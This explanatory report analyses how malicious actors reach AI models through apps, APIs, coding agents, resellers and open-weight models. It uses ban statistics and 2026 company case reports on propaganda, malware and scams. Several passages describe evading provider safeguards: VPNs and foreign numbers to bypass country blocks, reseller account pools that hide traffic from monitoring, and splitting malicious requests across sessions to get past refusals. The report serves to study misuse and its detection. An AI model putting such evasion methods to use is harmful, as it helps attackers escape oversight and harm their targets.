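# Which access channels malicious actors use to misuse AI models

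## How people reach AI models, and what providers can see

People use AI models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series by typing a request, called a prompt, in everyday language. Software sends the prompt to the computers that run the model and returns the answer. The company that runs the model is called the provider. Most use is ordinary, but some people use the models to run scams, break into networks, spread propaganda or make sexual images of people without their consent. Some of the companies that catch them publish what they find.

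An access channel is the product or arrangement through which a person's requests reach a model. The channel affects how much the provider learns about that person and what it can do about misuse. The provider's tools are much the same across channels. A classifier, a small automatic filter, scores each exchange and can stop it. Stored logs let software or staff review weeks of traffic. The provider can also ban the account, but this helps only if the account belongs to one identifiable person.

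### The channels

Consumer apps are websites or phone apps such as ChatGPT, available free or by monthly subscription. The provider runs the whole service and holds the user's email address, conversations, network address (which gives a rough location), and card details if they pay. In its privacy policy, OpenAI reserves the right to monitor anything users submit and to estimate their age.

None of this proves who the user is. Anthropic can ask for a government photo ID and a live selfie, but it does so only in a few situations, such as when someone wants certain capabilities, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. Signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country can also trigger a check, and accounts that fail it lose access, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). OpenAI asks for verification only for some products and models. Under its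 *API Organization Verification*, one person can verify only one account or organisation, but a person who fails keeps whatever access they already had.

An API (application programming interface) is the connection through which software sends requests to a model. The provider gives each customer a secret key, then answers any request that carries the key and bills the customer for it. A company might build a homework helper that serves a hundred thousand pupils through one key. The provider would see a large amount of text from one account and know almost nothing about the pupils. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Anthropic normally deletes API traffic within 30 days but keeps it longer when the law or the enforcement of its rules requires, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*.

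In a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, the model writes code, runs it and reads the results before choosing the next step. A session gives the provider more information than a chat does, because files, commands and error messages all pass through the model. A coding agent has no access rules of its own. Claude Code follows the settings of the API workspace or cloud account behind it, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains, and with a personal subscription it follows Anthropic's consumer rules.

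An enterprise tenant is an organisation's own managed account with a provider or cloud company, shared by its staff and software. The organisation, as well as the provider, can see activity on the account. It knows its employees by name and sets how long their chats are kept. It can also capture transcripts of coding-agent sessions on staff machines, which are kept for six years by default, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. The provider knows much less about individual employees than about the organisation, so an intruder using an employee's login initially looks like a legitimate customer.

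Some cloud platforms host another company's models. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, and who reads the prompts varies between them. It also changed during 2026:

- On Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, prompts to Claude stayed inside AWS until June. Then Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on the condition that customers send it their prompts and answers for 30 days, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. That condition has since gone. Under the current rules in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores the Fable traffic, reviews what its classifiers flag, and passes none of it to Anthropic.
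- Microsoft divides the work the other way round. Anthropic processes the prompts and answers, while Microsoft runs the connection and handles identity data.
- In August 2026 Google Cloud still required customers to share Fable 5 traffic with Anthropic, which is hard to square with Anthropic's own statement that the retained data stays in Google's cloud.

For most other models, Google logs only prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, for up to 90 days, and by default it exempts customers who have signed a master agreement. Microsoft considers requests to loosen abuse monitoring only from customers who have a Microsoft account team or are in an eligible programme. Large customers can therefore often get the least monitoring.

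An unauthorised reseller, also called a proxy service or transfer station, sells access to a provider's models without the provider's permission. Its software forwards each customer's prompt through one of the reseller's own accounts and returns the answer. The reseller usually has an account pool, which is a set of many accounts, often under false identities, used together so that losing one matters little. The provider can still read the text, but the name, card and location belong to the reseller or to someone it has stolen from. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) warned that software that merges accounts in this way can hide individual traffic patterns from safety monitoring. The reseller can also read everything its customers send and receive, and Anthropic found that some resellers save these conversations and sell them.

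The last channel is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. Many people instead pay a hosting company to run them, and the host then takes the provider's place. Microsoft, for example, processes the prompts and answers for models it hosts from its catalogue. Hosts may well monitor this traffic less closely. AWS stores flagged requests to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days but exempts the open-weight ones, presumably because a misuser could run the same files elsewhere. When people run a model on their own machines, no provider or host handles the requests. The model keeps any refusals the developer trained into it, but the user can try to train them out.

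| Channel | Identity, payment and location | Content | What the operator can block | Can it cut the user off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Email, card if paying, rough location; ID in some cases | Provider sees and stores it | Single exchanges; unsupported countries | Yes, but the person may open another account |
| API | Key holder's account, billing and network address; little about the key holder's own users | Provider sees it and usually stores it for up to 30 days | Single exchanges; particular models | Yes, for the key holder; end users only through the key holder |
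| Coding agent | Same as the account behind it | Prompts plus files, commands and results | Same as the account behind it | Same as the account behind it |
| Enterprise tenant | Provider knows the organisation; organisation knows its staff | Organisation can keep transcripts; provider's storage depends on the contract | Both can restrict use | Organisation can remove one person; provider can disable a key or the whole tenant |
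| Cloud platform hosting another company's models | Cloud company has account and billing; developer may have little | Cloud company, developer or both, depending on platform and model | Single exchanges; particular models | Yes, by the cloud company |
| Unauthorised reseller | Reseller has what its customer supplies; provider has the reseller's false or stolen details | Both see it; provider cannot readily separate one customer from another | Provider can block single exchanges | Provider can ban the reseller's accounts but cannot reach the customer |
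| Open-weight model, hosting company | Host has account and billing; developer has nothing | Host sees it; storage varies | Whatever the host chooses to filter | Yes, by the host, though other hosts may offer the same model |
| Open-weight model, self-hosted | Nothing | Nobody but the user sees it | Nothing after the download | No |

### Zero data retention

Several cells in the table depend on whether the customer has zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not keep the content of the customer's requests. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI staff have nothing to review once the system has processed a request. The exception is images that a classifier flags as possible child abuse material, which OpenAI keeps and reports because American law requires it.

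Under this arrangement, classifiers still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic keeps their verdicts but discards the text. It therefore can't examine the text of many requests together. A burglar's questions about one lock, one alarm and one street may each look innocent, and so may the individual steps of a cyberattack that an agent carries out over many sessions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* makes this argument, and adds that stolen company credentials are hard to spot without a record of normal traffic.

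Zero data retention never applied to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, and API customers need OpenAI's approval to get it. A criminal with a new account would probably not get it. They could more plausibly steal access from a customer who has it or go through an intermediary who does. Anthropic has described one platform in an unsupported region that used such a service to hide its users' prompts.

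Both companies are now changing the terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days' storage for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, on every platform. Eligible customers are temporarily exempt. Anthropic's replacement scheme lets customers store the data themselves while the company's software scans it and sends them any alerts. OpenAI is testing a similar design, in which its staff would learn the type of activity but not see the text. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an outside comparison from August 2026, neither company had explained in detail how its software reads data that its staff cannot, or published an independent audit.

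### Channel and means of acquisition

An access channel is the route requests take to a model. The means of acquisition is how a person got access: by opening an account in their own name, giving a false identity, buying from a reseller, stealing access, or downloading a model. People often confuse the two, which makes counts of misuse by channel unreliable.

A single case of misuse can fall under several access channels. If an intruder finds a company's key in carelessly published code and uses it to send requests, one analyst may file the case under "API" because of how the requests arrive, another under "enterprise" because the key belongs to a company, and a third under "stolen credentials" because of how the intruder got access. Anyone who adds up their three tables counts one crime three times. The case could also be filed under coding agents if the intruder uses the key to run one,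 or under resellers if the intruder is the customer of a reseller who bought the key.

Resellers fall on both sides of the distinction between channels and means of acquisition. For the customer, the reseller is a channel, and buying from it is a means of acquisition. The provider may not see a reseller, only a few hundred consumer or API accounts behaving oddly. A statement such as "most misuse comes through the API" can therefore be true of the provider's records and still miss how the misusers got access.

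An identity check at sign-up applies to anyone who opens an account, whichever product they then use. It doesn't stop someone from using a stolen API key, because the key's owner has already passed the check.

### Three senses of "concentrate"

Whether misuse is concentrated in one channel depends on the measure, such as the number of actors, the volume of requests, or the severity of the harm.

In an invented example, 900 small-time scammers each send 20 requests through a consumer app in one month. One company covertly copies a model's abilities by sending 10 million requests through a reseller's accounts. One intruder sends 5,000 requests with a stolen key and steals a city's medical records. The consumer app accounts for over 99% of the actors, and the reseller accounts for over 99% of the requests. Most people would consider the stolen key the most severe case, though it involves only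 one actor in 902 and about one request in 2,000.

Each measure of misuse has its own problems. Providers count accounts because accounts are what they can ban, but the number of accounts is a poor estimate of the number of people. A single actor may run thousands of accounts, and Anthropic traced one account to a reseller relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Volume is easier to measure, but it gives more weight to whatever an actor can automate. Requests from a campaign to harvest training data will outnumber everything else in the logs, regardless of how much harm the campaign does. People mostly care about severity, which has no agreed unit. Another measure is how much of the harm the AI added, which Anthropic calls uplift. Anthropic judges it by speed, scale and depth, which leaves plenty of room for opinion.

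### Who is in a position to look

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases someone can observe differ systematically from all the cases that exist. It is severe in research on AI misuse because every observer sees some access channels but not others.

Providers have the closest view of misuse on their own services. Their enforcement totals, such as the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, cover every kind of violation, including use from an unsupported country, so they reflect the level of enforcement as much as the level of malicious use. Enforcement also varies by channel. Anthropic says it matches uploads against known child abuse images on its first-party services, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how much of this material passes through the cloud platforms that resell Claude.

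Case reports give more detail, including prompts, targets and sometimes names, but companies choose which cases to include. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel. Its analysis of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity covered only those with enough detail to classify by technique, which presumably favours long sessions over brief ones. Companies also have commercial reasons to publish some cases and not others. If more business customers hold their own monitoring data and receive the alerts, some evidence that now reaches a provider's investigators will go to the customer instead, who may have good reason not to disclose it.

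Security companies and incident responders work from victims' machines, malicious software and the attackers' own servers. They can detect misuse of any model, including one that a criminal runs at home, but they often cannot tell which channel the criminal used. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group found a criminal group with an attack on a previously unknown software flaw and concluded with high confidence, from the style of the code, that an AI model had helped. Google did not believe the model was its own Gemini, and it did not name another. Malware sometimes reveals the channel, as when it contains a key and contacts a provider's API each time it runs. Such evidence overrepresents API use, because someone who asks a chat app for help and pastes the answer into a file leaves no similar trace.

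Researchers who monitor criminal markets can see accounts, API keys and resold access offered for sale, and roughly what they cost. The listings don't show who bought the access or why, and some may be scams.

The remaining evidence is of the harm done, and comes from victims' complaints, reports to child protection hotlines, and researchers' counts of websites that make sexual images. It depends least on providers' cooperation, and may be the only evidence available for self-hosted models. But a victim who finds a fake image of herself online can seldom tell which model produced it or how its maker got access to the model.

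## What counts of banned accounts and recorded incidents show

The closest thing to a published count of misuse by access channel is limited to one provider and one kind of harm. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% of them had misused Claude Code. Accounts that used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk scores.

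The data fall well short of showing that most cyber misuse runs through coding agents or that it is no more dangerous there than elsewhere, though a quick reading suggests both.

### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators found the accounts, and the team kept only those it knew enough about. It summarised each account's activity, identified the methods used, and matched them to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques. This produced 13,873 observations. The median account had used Claude for 16 different techniques.

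Most of this was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to write malicious software, and 65% used it to disguise files or information. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others inside the victim's network). Between the first and second six months of the year, observations of account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid accounts inside a network, rose 8.9%, while phishing fell 8.6%.

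The team then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three factors: the threat the actor poses, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the impact, whether observed or only possible. Security teams often multiply such factors, so a zero in any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them to keep partial cases visible. In their example, a novice experiments with a coding agent and ends up with a working exploit that can spread by itself. The novice has no malicious intent, so multiplication would give a score of zero, although the model has produced something dangerous.

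The score therefore ranks accounts by how worrying they look and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The average score was 46.8, but accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, and no other technique distinguished high scorers as well. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study to 56.1% in the second, though the team acknowledges that better detection may explain some of the rise.

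### What the comparison between interfaces supports

The 80% figure depends on which accounts left enough detail to be included in the study. A provider sees more through a coding agent than through a chat, so a banned Claude Code account is more likely to leave enough detail to classify. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic banned 1,000 accounts for cyber misuse and half had used Claude Code. If 80% of the Claude Code accounts left enough detail but only 20% of the others did, the study would include 400 Claude Code accounts and 100 others. Claude Code's share would then appear to be 80% when it was really 50%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how strong the real effect was.

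One account may use several interfaces, so a person who plans a scam in the chat app and writes the malware in Claude Code counts towards both. Chat's share could therefore be 30% or 90% without contradicting the 80% figure, but Guru and colleagues' text gives no matching share for chat or the API. The 80% figure also does not measure volume.

The labels overlap. Coding work has been shifting from Claude's chat app to Anthropic's API, and Claude Code makes up a growing share of that API traffic, The Decoder reported from Anthropic's usage data. The same session can therefore be "API" in one count and "Claude Code" in another. The distinction between chat and agent is also becoming less clear. In September 2026, Anthropic began merging its chat app with Cowork, an agent for office work, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

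The finding on risk scores has a different weakness. Guru and colleagues write in their summary of findings that the platform has "no bearing" on how high-risk an actor's actions are, but they later report only that they found no statistically significant difference between the groups. That is a weaker result, because a real difference can go undetected when groups are small.

The chat-only and API-only groups must have been fairly small. If 80% of the 832 accounts misused Claude Code, the two groups together had at most about 166 accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and that 500 accounts used only coding agents. With 80 accounts in the chat-only group, the study would miss a true gap of 3.5 points about half the time. With 16 accounts in the API-only group, it would miss a gap of 7.5 points about half the time. A gap as large as the one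 for lateral movement, about 10 points, would probably have shown up. The comparison is therefore decent evidence against a very large difference between interfaces, but weak evidence against a modest one.

The study also compares only accounts that Anthropic had already banned. If Anthropic bans and documents an account only once its activity looks serious, then every account in the study has passed roughly the same threshold, and their scores will tend to be similar. This could happen even if one in ten misusers of the coding agent passed the threshold and only one in a hundred misusers of the chat app did. The study therefore can't show which channel is more likely to turn an ill-intentioned user into a serious one, which is probably what most readers want to know.

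The impact part of the score has a related problem, because Anthropic scores mainly what it can see. When Claude Code runs an attack, the results come back through the model. A chat user who copies a script and runs it elsewhere may do just as much damage, but Anthropic would have to learn about it from somebody else. The true risk from chat-only accounts may therefore be higher than their scores suggest.

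Averages also hide the worst cases. In the second half of the study, 56.1% of accounts scored medium or higher, and Guru and colleagues say a majority scored medium. Fewer than about 6% can therefore have scored high or critical, the top two tiers, which leaves few accounts to compare across three interfaces.

Yet the team's own account suggests that the channel may matter a great deal for the few most dangerous actors, even if investigators can learn little from it about a typical banned account. The team says these actors stand out for their scaffolding, the software an attacker builds around a model so that it can carry out one stage of an attack after another without help. The actor behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. The difference was that Claude Code carried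 out many stages of the attack on its own. An attacker can build something similar on the API, but hardly in a chat window, where a person has to copy every command across by hand.

All of this evidence concerns one provider's models, Anthropic's. Skilled attackers may choose open-source models or another provider to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out. The 2026 edition of Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual survey of security breaches, is not independent confirmation, because its section on AI uses an earlier cut of the same data, covering 793 actors, according to the security blog jcmunera (2026).

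### The missing base rate

Even if the 80% figure were exactly right, it would not show that coding agents attract more misuse than other channels. That depends on the base rate, which is how many ordinary users have coding agents.

Take 100,000 users of Claude who are comparable to the banned ones in every respect except the misuse, and suppose 40% of them use the coding agent. Anthropic then bans 1,000 of the 100,000, and 800 of the banned accounts used the agent:

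- Among the 40,000 with the agent, 800 bans make a rate of 2%.
- Among the 60,000 without it, 200 bans make a rate of 0.33%.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 comparable users are banned, and 800 of those banned have the coding agent. If 40% of all the users have the agent, those with it are six times as likely to be banned as those without it. If 80% have it, the ban rate is 1% in both groups. The 80% share of bans therefore doesn't show whether agent users are banned more often unless we also know how many users have the agent.

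If a fraction *p* of comparable users have the agent, the ratio between the two rates is 4 × (1 − *p*) / *p*, where 4 is 80% divided by 20%.

| Share of comparable users with the coding agent | Rate of bans among them, relative to users without it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 16 times as high |
| 40% | 6 times as high |
| 60% | 2.7 times as high |
| 80% | The same |
| 90% | Less than half |

The selection problem affects this too. If the true share among banned accounts were 50%, as in the earlier example, the sixfold rate in the second row would fall to one and a half times.

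Anthropic has not published the number that would show which row is right. Its June 2026 Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, compares what people do in chat and in Claude Code, but the main text doesn't give the share of users on each. Anthropic evidently has the data, because for the same study Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 survey respondents to samples of their sessions across the chat app, Cowork and Claude Code. In separate research on coding agents, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. That is fewer than two sessions each, and these users average 20 hours a week with the tool, so the sessions are a sample and don't show the total number of users. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing doesn't give the number of active Claude Code users either, according to Amplifying's *Claude Code*, a page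 that tracks the product.

Subscription data don't help much in interpreting the 80% figure. Claude Code comes with every paid individual plan, from $20 a month, so nearly every individual subscriber has access to it. That figure covers accounts that misused the tool, so the matching base rate is the share of people who actually use it.

Two-thirds of the banned accounts wrote malware, so the fair comparison is with people who write software, who are far more likely to use a coding agent than Claude's users as a whole. At Uber, 84% of engineers were using Claude Code at least monthly by April 2026, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a commercial website. Uber is almost certainly not typical, since it had given its whole engineering team access four months earlier, but its figure shows that a base rate of 80% is possible among programmers, and so are the results in the bottom half of the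 table. If programmers who use Claude typically used the agent at Uber's rate, the banned accounts would be slightly less likely than their peers to use it.

The share of ordinary users who use Claude Code also changed during the study period. The tool was a research preview when the period began in March 2025 and became generally available that May. Its weekly users doubled in the first six weeks of 2026, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. A single share for the whole year therefore combines months when few people had the tool with months when many did. Monthly shares, each compared with the same month's share among ordinary users, would be more informative.

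My best guess is that cyber misusers use the coding agent somewhat more than other users do, but much less than six times as much. Many programmers took it up in the same year, and the way accounts were selected over-represents its users. The evidence is also consistent with no difference, or with cyber misusers using it less.

Even a higher rate of misuse in Claude Code wouldn't mean that the coding agent caused it. According to the June index, 54% of Claude Code sessions run on Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable lines of models, compared with 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. Attackers who want the strongest model may therefore end up in Claude Code.

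If four in five of the well-documented cyber accounts pass through Claude Code, a detector there has a chance to catch most of them, whatever the base rate among ordinary users. But the more ordinary users a channel has, the more innocent people a detector will wrongly flag for each attacker it catches.

### Providers' totals of banned accounts

Providers also publish total ban counts, which cover far more accounts with far less detail about each. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the previous half-year's number. The 832 accounts in the cyber study equal about one in 2,600 of the bans in 2025.

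Anthropic does not break these totals down by product or by reason. Bans reflect enforcement as much as misuse, so the jump could come from stricter detection or more users rather than an eightfold rise in malicious use. Anthropic may also have changed which bans it counts. In August 2025 it described its enforcement as action against breaches of its Usage Policy, but by January 2026 the description also named its consumer and commercial terms and its rules on supported countries. It is unclear whether the count widened with the wording, so the first number is an unreliable baseline for the other two.

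Appeals give some indication of how accurate bans are. Users appealed about 52,000 bans in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 of them, or 3%. In the first half of 2026, it reversed 42,000 of 398,000 appealed bans, or nearly 11%. Among users who appealed, the later bans seem to have caught a larger share who had done nothing wrong. Counting every banned account as a misuser would therefore be less accurate for 2026 than for 2025.

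Reports of child sexual abuse material seem easier to compare across companies, since American providers send them to the same body, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI sent 126,597 reports, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and Anthropic sent 15,079. But OpenAI says it may file several reports about the same user or the same piece of content, so the totals don't count people. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from matching content against known material, so they mostly record people uploading existing images and show little about what anyone did with a model. The totals also don't separate the chat app from the API.

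The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to disclose how they moderate content. Anthropic's reports under the act cover certain features of Claude.ai, its chat app, but not the API or Claude Code. They therefore provide at most a count of misuse for one channel, without the total usage needed to calculate a rate.

### Collections of public incidents

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI, mostly from the news. They could in principle cover every access channel, but researchers have mostly used them to study other questions.

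*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorted 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection, by type of threat. Unreliable outputs and bias were the most common failures, so most of the sample wasn't misuse, but the paper calls misuse the most prevalent threat from generative AI. Its misuse category ranges from deepfakes and disinformation to employees using AI tools their company hasn't approved, so the people in it may have reached models in very different ways.

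Another academic tally, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), sorted 319 incidents from 2011 to 2024 by company, using a sample of AI vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of them, and safety failures and limitations another 25%. Twitter, now X, had the largest share of the misuse category, at 28%. For most of those years Twitter was known as a place where people posted fakes, not as a supplier of tools for making them, so many of these incidents were presumably recorded under the site where a fake spread. The company in an incident record can therefore be the maker of the model, the service that ran it, or the place where the victim came across the result, and only the first two are relevant to access channels.

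Company filings are even vaguer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 recorded incidents with what companies tell their investors. It reproduces a quarterly filing from April 2026 in which a company warns of attackers "exploiting the use of generative and agentic AI technologies", without specifying whether those attackers have accounts, stolen keys or their own copies of a model.

Older tallies also miss newer channels. Google DeepMind's 2024 study of about 200 misuse cases predates Claude Code, which now appears in four-fifths of Anthropic's cyber sample. The study is still useful as a record of misuse from a time when it mostly meant asking a model for text, images or audio.

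News reports also reveal little about access, because journalists, like victims, seldom know which model was involved. An incident database could still record the access channel and the means of acquisition in separate fields, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. "Unknown" would probably be the most common entry for years, but the share of unknowns would show how much of the recorded harm has a known route, which nobody can say at present.

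## What company case reports show about accounts that actors open themselves

The case reports that AI companies publish are the best public evidence of what individual actors did with their accounts, which totals of banned accounts don't show. In these reports, investigators describe a group they caught, what it used the model for and sometimes how it got access. In most of the 2026 cases, as far as the companies disclose, the actors opened accounts themselves, often while hiding which country they were in.

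The cases also give some support to the common assumption that propagandists and scammers use chat apps while hackers use coding agents, but less than they first appear to.

### Fifty-seven cases from 2026

The table below covers 57 cases. Of these, 44 come from the report that Anthropic published in September 2026. The other 13 come from five OpenAI publications:

- seven from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February
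- two from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June
- one from OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July
- one from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August
- two from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October

The table leaves out both companies' 2025 reports. It also leaves out Google, whose reports sort the evidence by country and method more than by operation.

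The coding follows these rules:

- Each operation with its own heading or label counts as one case, however many people or accounts took part.
- The harm is the one under which the company filed the case. OpenAI has one case of "virtual targeting", in which users probably based in China drafted approaches to American officials, and it sits with surveillance.
- A product counts only if the company names it. A French advertising agency's prompts demanded output in a fixed format that software could read, which suggests the API, but Anthropic doesn't say so, and the case goes under "not stated".
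- "ChatGPT accounts" count as the chat app, although a ChatGPT account also opens Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.
- Cases that ran wholly or partly through a reseller, a large pool of fake accounts or stolen keys have their own column, whatever the product. One of these groups only pretended to resell Claude.

| Harm | Cases | Chat app | Coding agent | API | More than one product | Reseller, large account pool or stolen key | Not stated |
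|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | 18 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Surveillance and targeting of individuals | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Illicit distillation (covertly training a model on another's outputs) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Intrusions and data theft | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Biological research of concern | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
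| Scams | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **57** | **13** | **5** | **1** | **2** | **14** | **22** |

In 22 cases, all of them Anthropic's, the company doesn't say which product the actor used. These make up half of Anthropic's total. OpenAI mentions ChatGPT accounts in every case, so it supplies 12 of the 13 cases in the chat column. Depending on which products the actors used in the 22 cases, the share of all cases that ran only on a chat app could range from 23% to 61%.

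Anthropic's research gives some idea of how much its case reports leave out. In the study by Guru, Moix and Klein, about 80% of the accounts banned for cyber misuse had misused Claude Code. Yet Anthropic names Claude Code in only one of the six intrusion cases, which involved a Russian espionage group that ran much of its work through the tool. Another case describes a lead agent assigning work to many subagents in parallel, which looks a lot like Claude Code. The small numbers in the coding-agent column are therefore weak evidence of low use.

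The companies also say little about how people got their accounts. Setting aside the 14 cases that involved resellers, large pools or stolen keys leaves 43. In at least ten of those, the company mentions a rented server or a VPN, a service that makes a user's traffic appear to come from somewhere else. The companies rarely say what name, email address or payment card the actor supplied, so outsiders can't tell which accounts people opened in their own names and which they opened in false ones.

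### Registering from a blocked country

Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran. According to Anthropic, staff of three Iranian state propaganda bodies got around the block with VPNs and used foreign phone numbers to register and verify their accounts. One body belongs to Iran's culture ministry, another ran what it called a cognitive warfare command room from a seminary in Mashhad, and the third was a state-run "cultural observatory". Anthropic labels the case GTG-34001, where GTG stands for "generative threat group", its term for actors it has caught misusing AI.

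Anthropic removed three accounts. The people behind them used Claude to write doctrine manuals, invent personas, plan campaigns and build lists of targets. They turned government intelligence bulletins into posts in six languages, with plans for 20, and made the posts look like the work of foreign writers or ordinary citizens. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, they attributed false claims to Western research institutes. The Mashhad operation used dozens of activists and paid to promote its content on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Three accounts served an operation with a large staff, which is another reason to distrust account numbers as a measure of misuse.

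The actors tried to hide who they were, but in their chats with Claude they repeatedly mentioned their location, institution and job. Some of their documents also carried official branding in the footer.

Actors reveal who they are often enough that it looks like a pattern. In one Anthropic case, a user compiling files on religious leaders disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. OpenAI found scam workers in Cambodia who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Habits can also help identify actors who don't disclose this. One group claimed to work for a company in Hong Kong, but OpenAI linked it to mainland China partly because its members wrote in the simplified characters used there and were mostly active during mainland business hours.

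Company case reports can't establish that reading what users type identifies them better than any check at sign-up, because investigators can only describe the people they managed to identify. Someone who used a VPN and a foreign phone number, and was careful about what they typed, would either be missing from the reports or appear as an unattributed account. The cases do show that phone numbers and network addresses are easy to fake, but not how many careful users went unidentified.

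Sign-up checks can also happen too early to detect misuse. Anthropic found nine accounts connected to a group in Russia that was building software for a swarm of attack drones. The group opened the accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began the drone work only in mid-May. Eight of the nine did only ordinary freelance work. The group hid its location, so a strict check might have stopped it for being in Russia, but its early behaviour would not have revealed a weapons project.

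### One person with many accounts

A single Iranian developer, or a small group acting as one, used free Claude.ai accounts to build malware targeting people inside Iran. Anthropic calls this case GTG-30006. The accounts were spread over 16 "organisations", Anthropic's term for the unit an account belongs to, each with a single user. The developer made web pages that served malicious content only to visitors with Iranian network addresses. The pages' themes included a made-up Persian news brand and tools for getting round censorship.

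The software was fairly extensive for something made in a free chat app. One program recorded keystrokes and took screenshots, with a focus on the messaging app Telegram, and could also collect passwords saved in a browser. Other scripts were designed to copy whole mailboxes from Microsoft 365.

Claude refused nine out of ten of the obviously malicious requests. It did less well when the developer split the work into small web-development tasks across separate sessions. Anthropic saw the developer use Claude to build and test the tools, but did not see live attacks. Nobody has published how many Iranians the software reached.

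Because free accounts need no payment card, the provider lacked one of the few things it could have used to connect 16 accounts to one person. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, reports that around 2 November 2026 OpenAI began limiting how many paid accounts can share one device or payment card. Because that limit covers only paid accounts, a rule like it would not affect 16 free accounts.

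The other well-documented case of one person with many accounts is GTG-54006. Someone in Gaibandha, a rural district of Bangladesh, rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. A custom script used Claude's API to repeatedly request batches of 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The stories favoured the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising, and attacked its opponents. They were meant for livestreams aimed at rural supporters who couldn't read well, and the operator wrote, "No one knows the news is fake."

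The total was at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. Both numbers work out at about 100 batches, or three or four for each of the 29 accounts, which is very little text. The number of accounts would make this look like a big operation, even though it made very few requests compared with any commercial customer.

Anthropic found videos matching the output on several Facebook, YouTube and TikTok channels, but no sign that they spread further. It found no evidence that the party had directed or funded the work. It expects the operator to try again with new accounts, so it built detectors based on the operator's habits.

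### A scam that used ChatGPT and the API

In February 2026 OpenAI described a romance scam, very probably based in Cambodia, that targeted Indonesian men. OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The scammers used ChatGPT and the API for different tasks.

The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating agency, and paid to show them to men interested in things like golf and yachts. The advertisements led to an automated chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram. There, automated software running on the API and human workers using ChatGPT both handled the conversation. The men then joined a fake dating platform, where a "mentor" pressed them to complete a series of paid tasks, each more expensive than the last. The scammers then invented a final fee,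 which they called the "kill", and blocked the victim once he had paid as much as he could.

Staff also used ChatGPT for office work, such as translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, analysing the accounts and writing daily reports that gave an estimated "kill" value for each victim. They also asked it how to connect their software to OpenAI's API.

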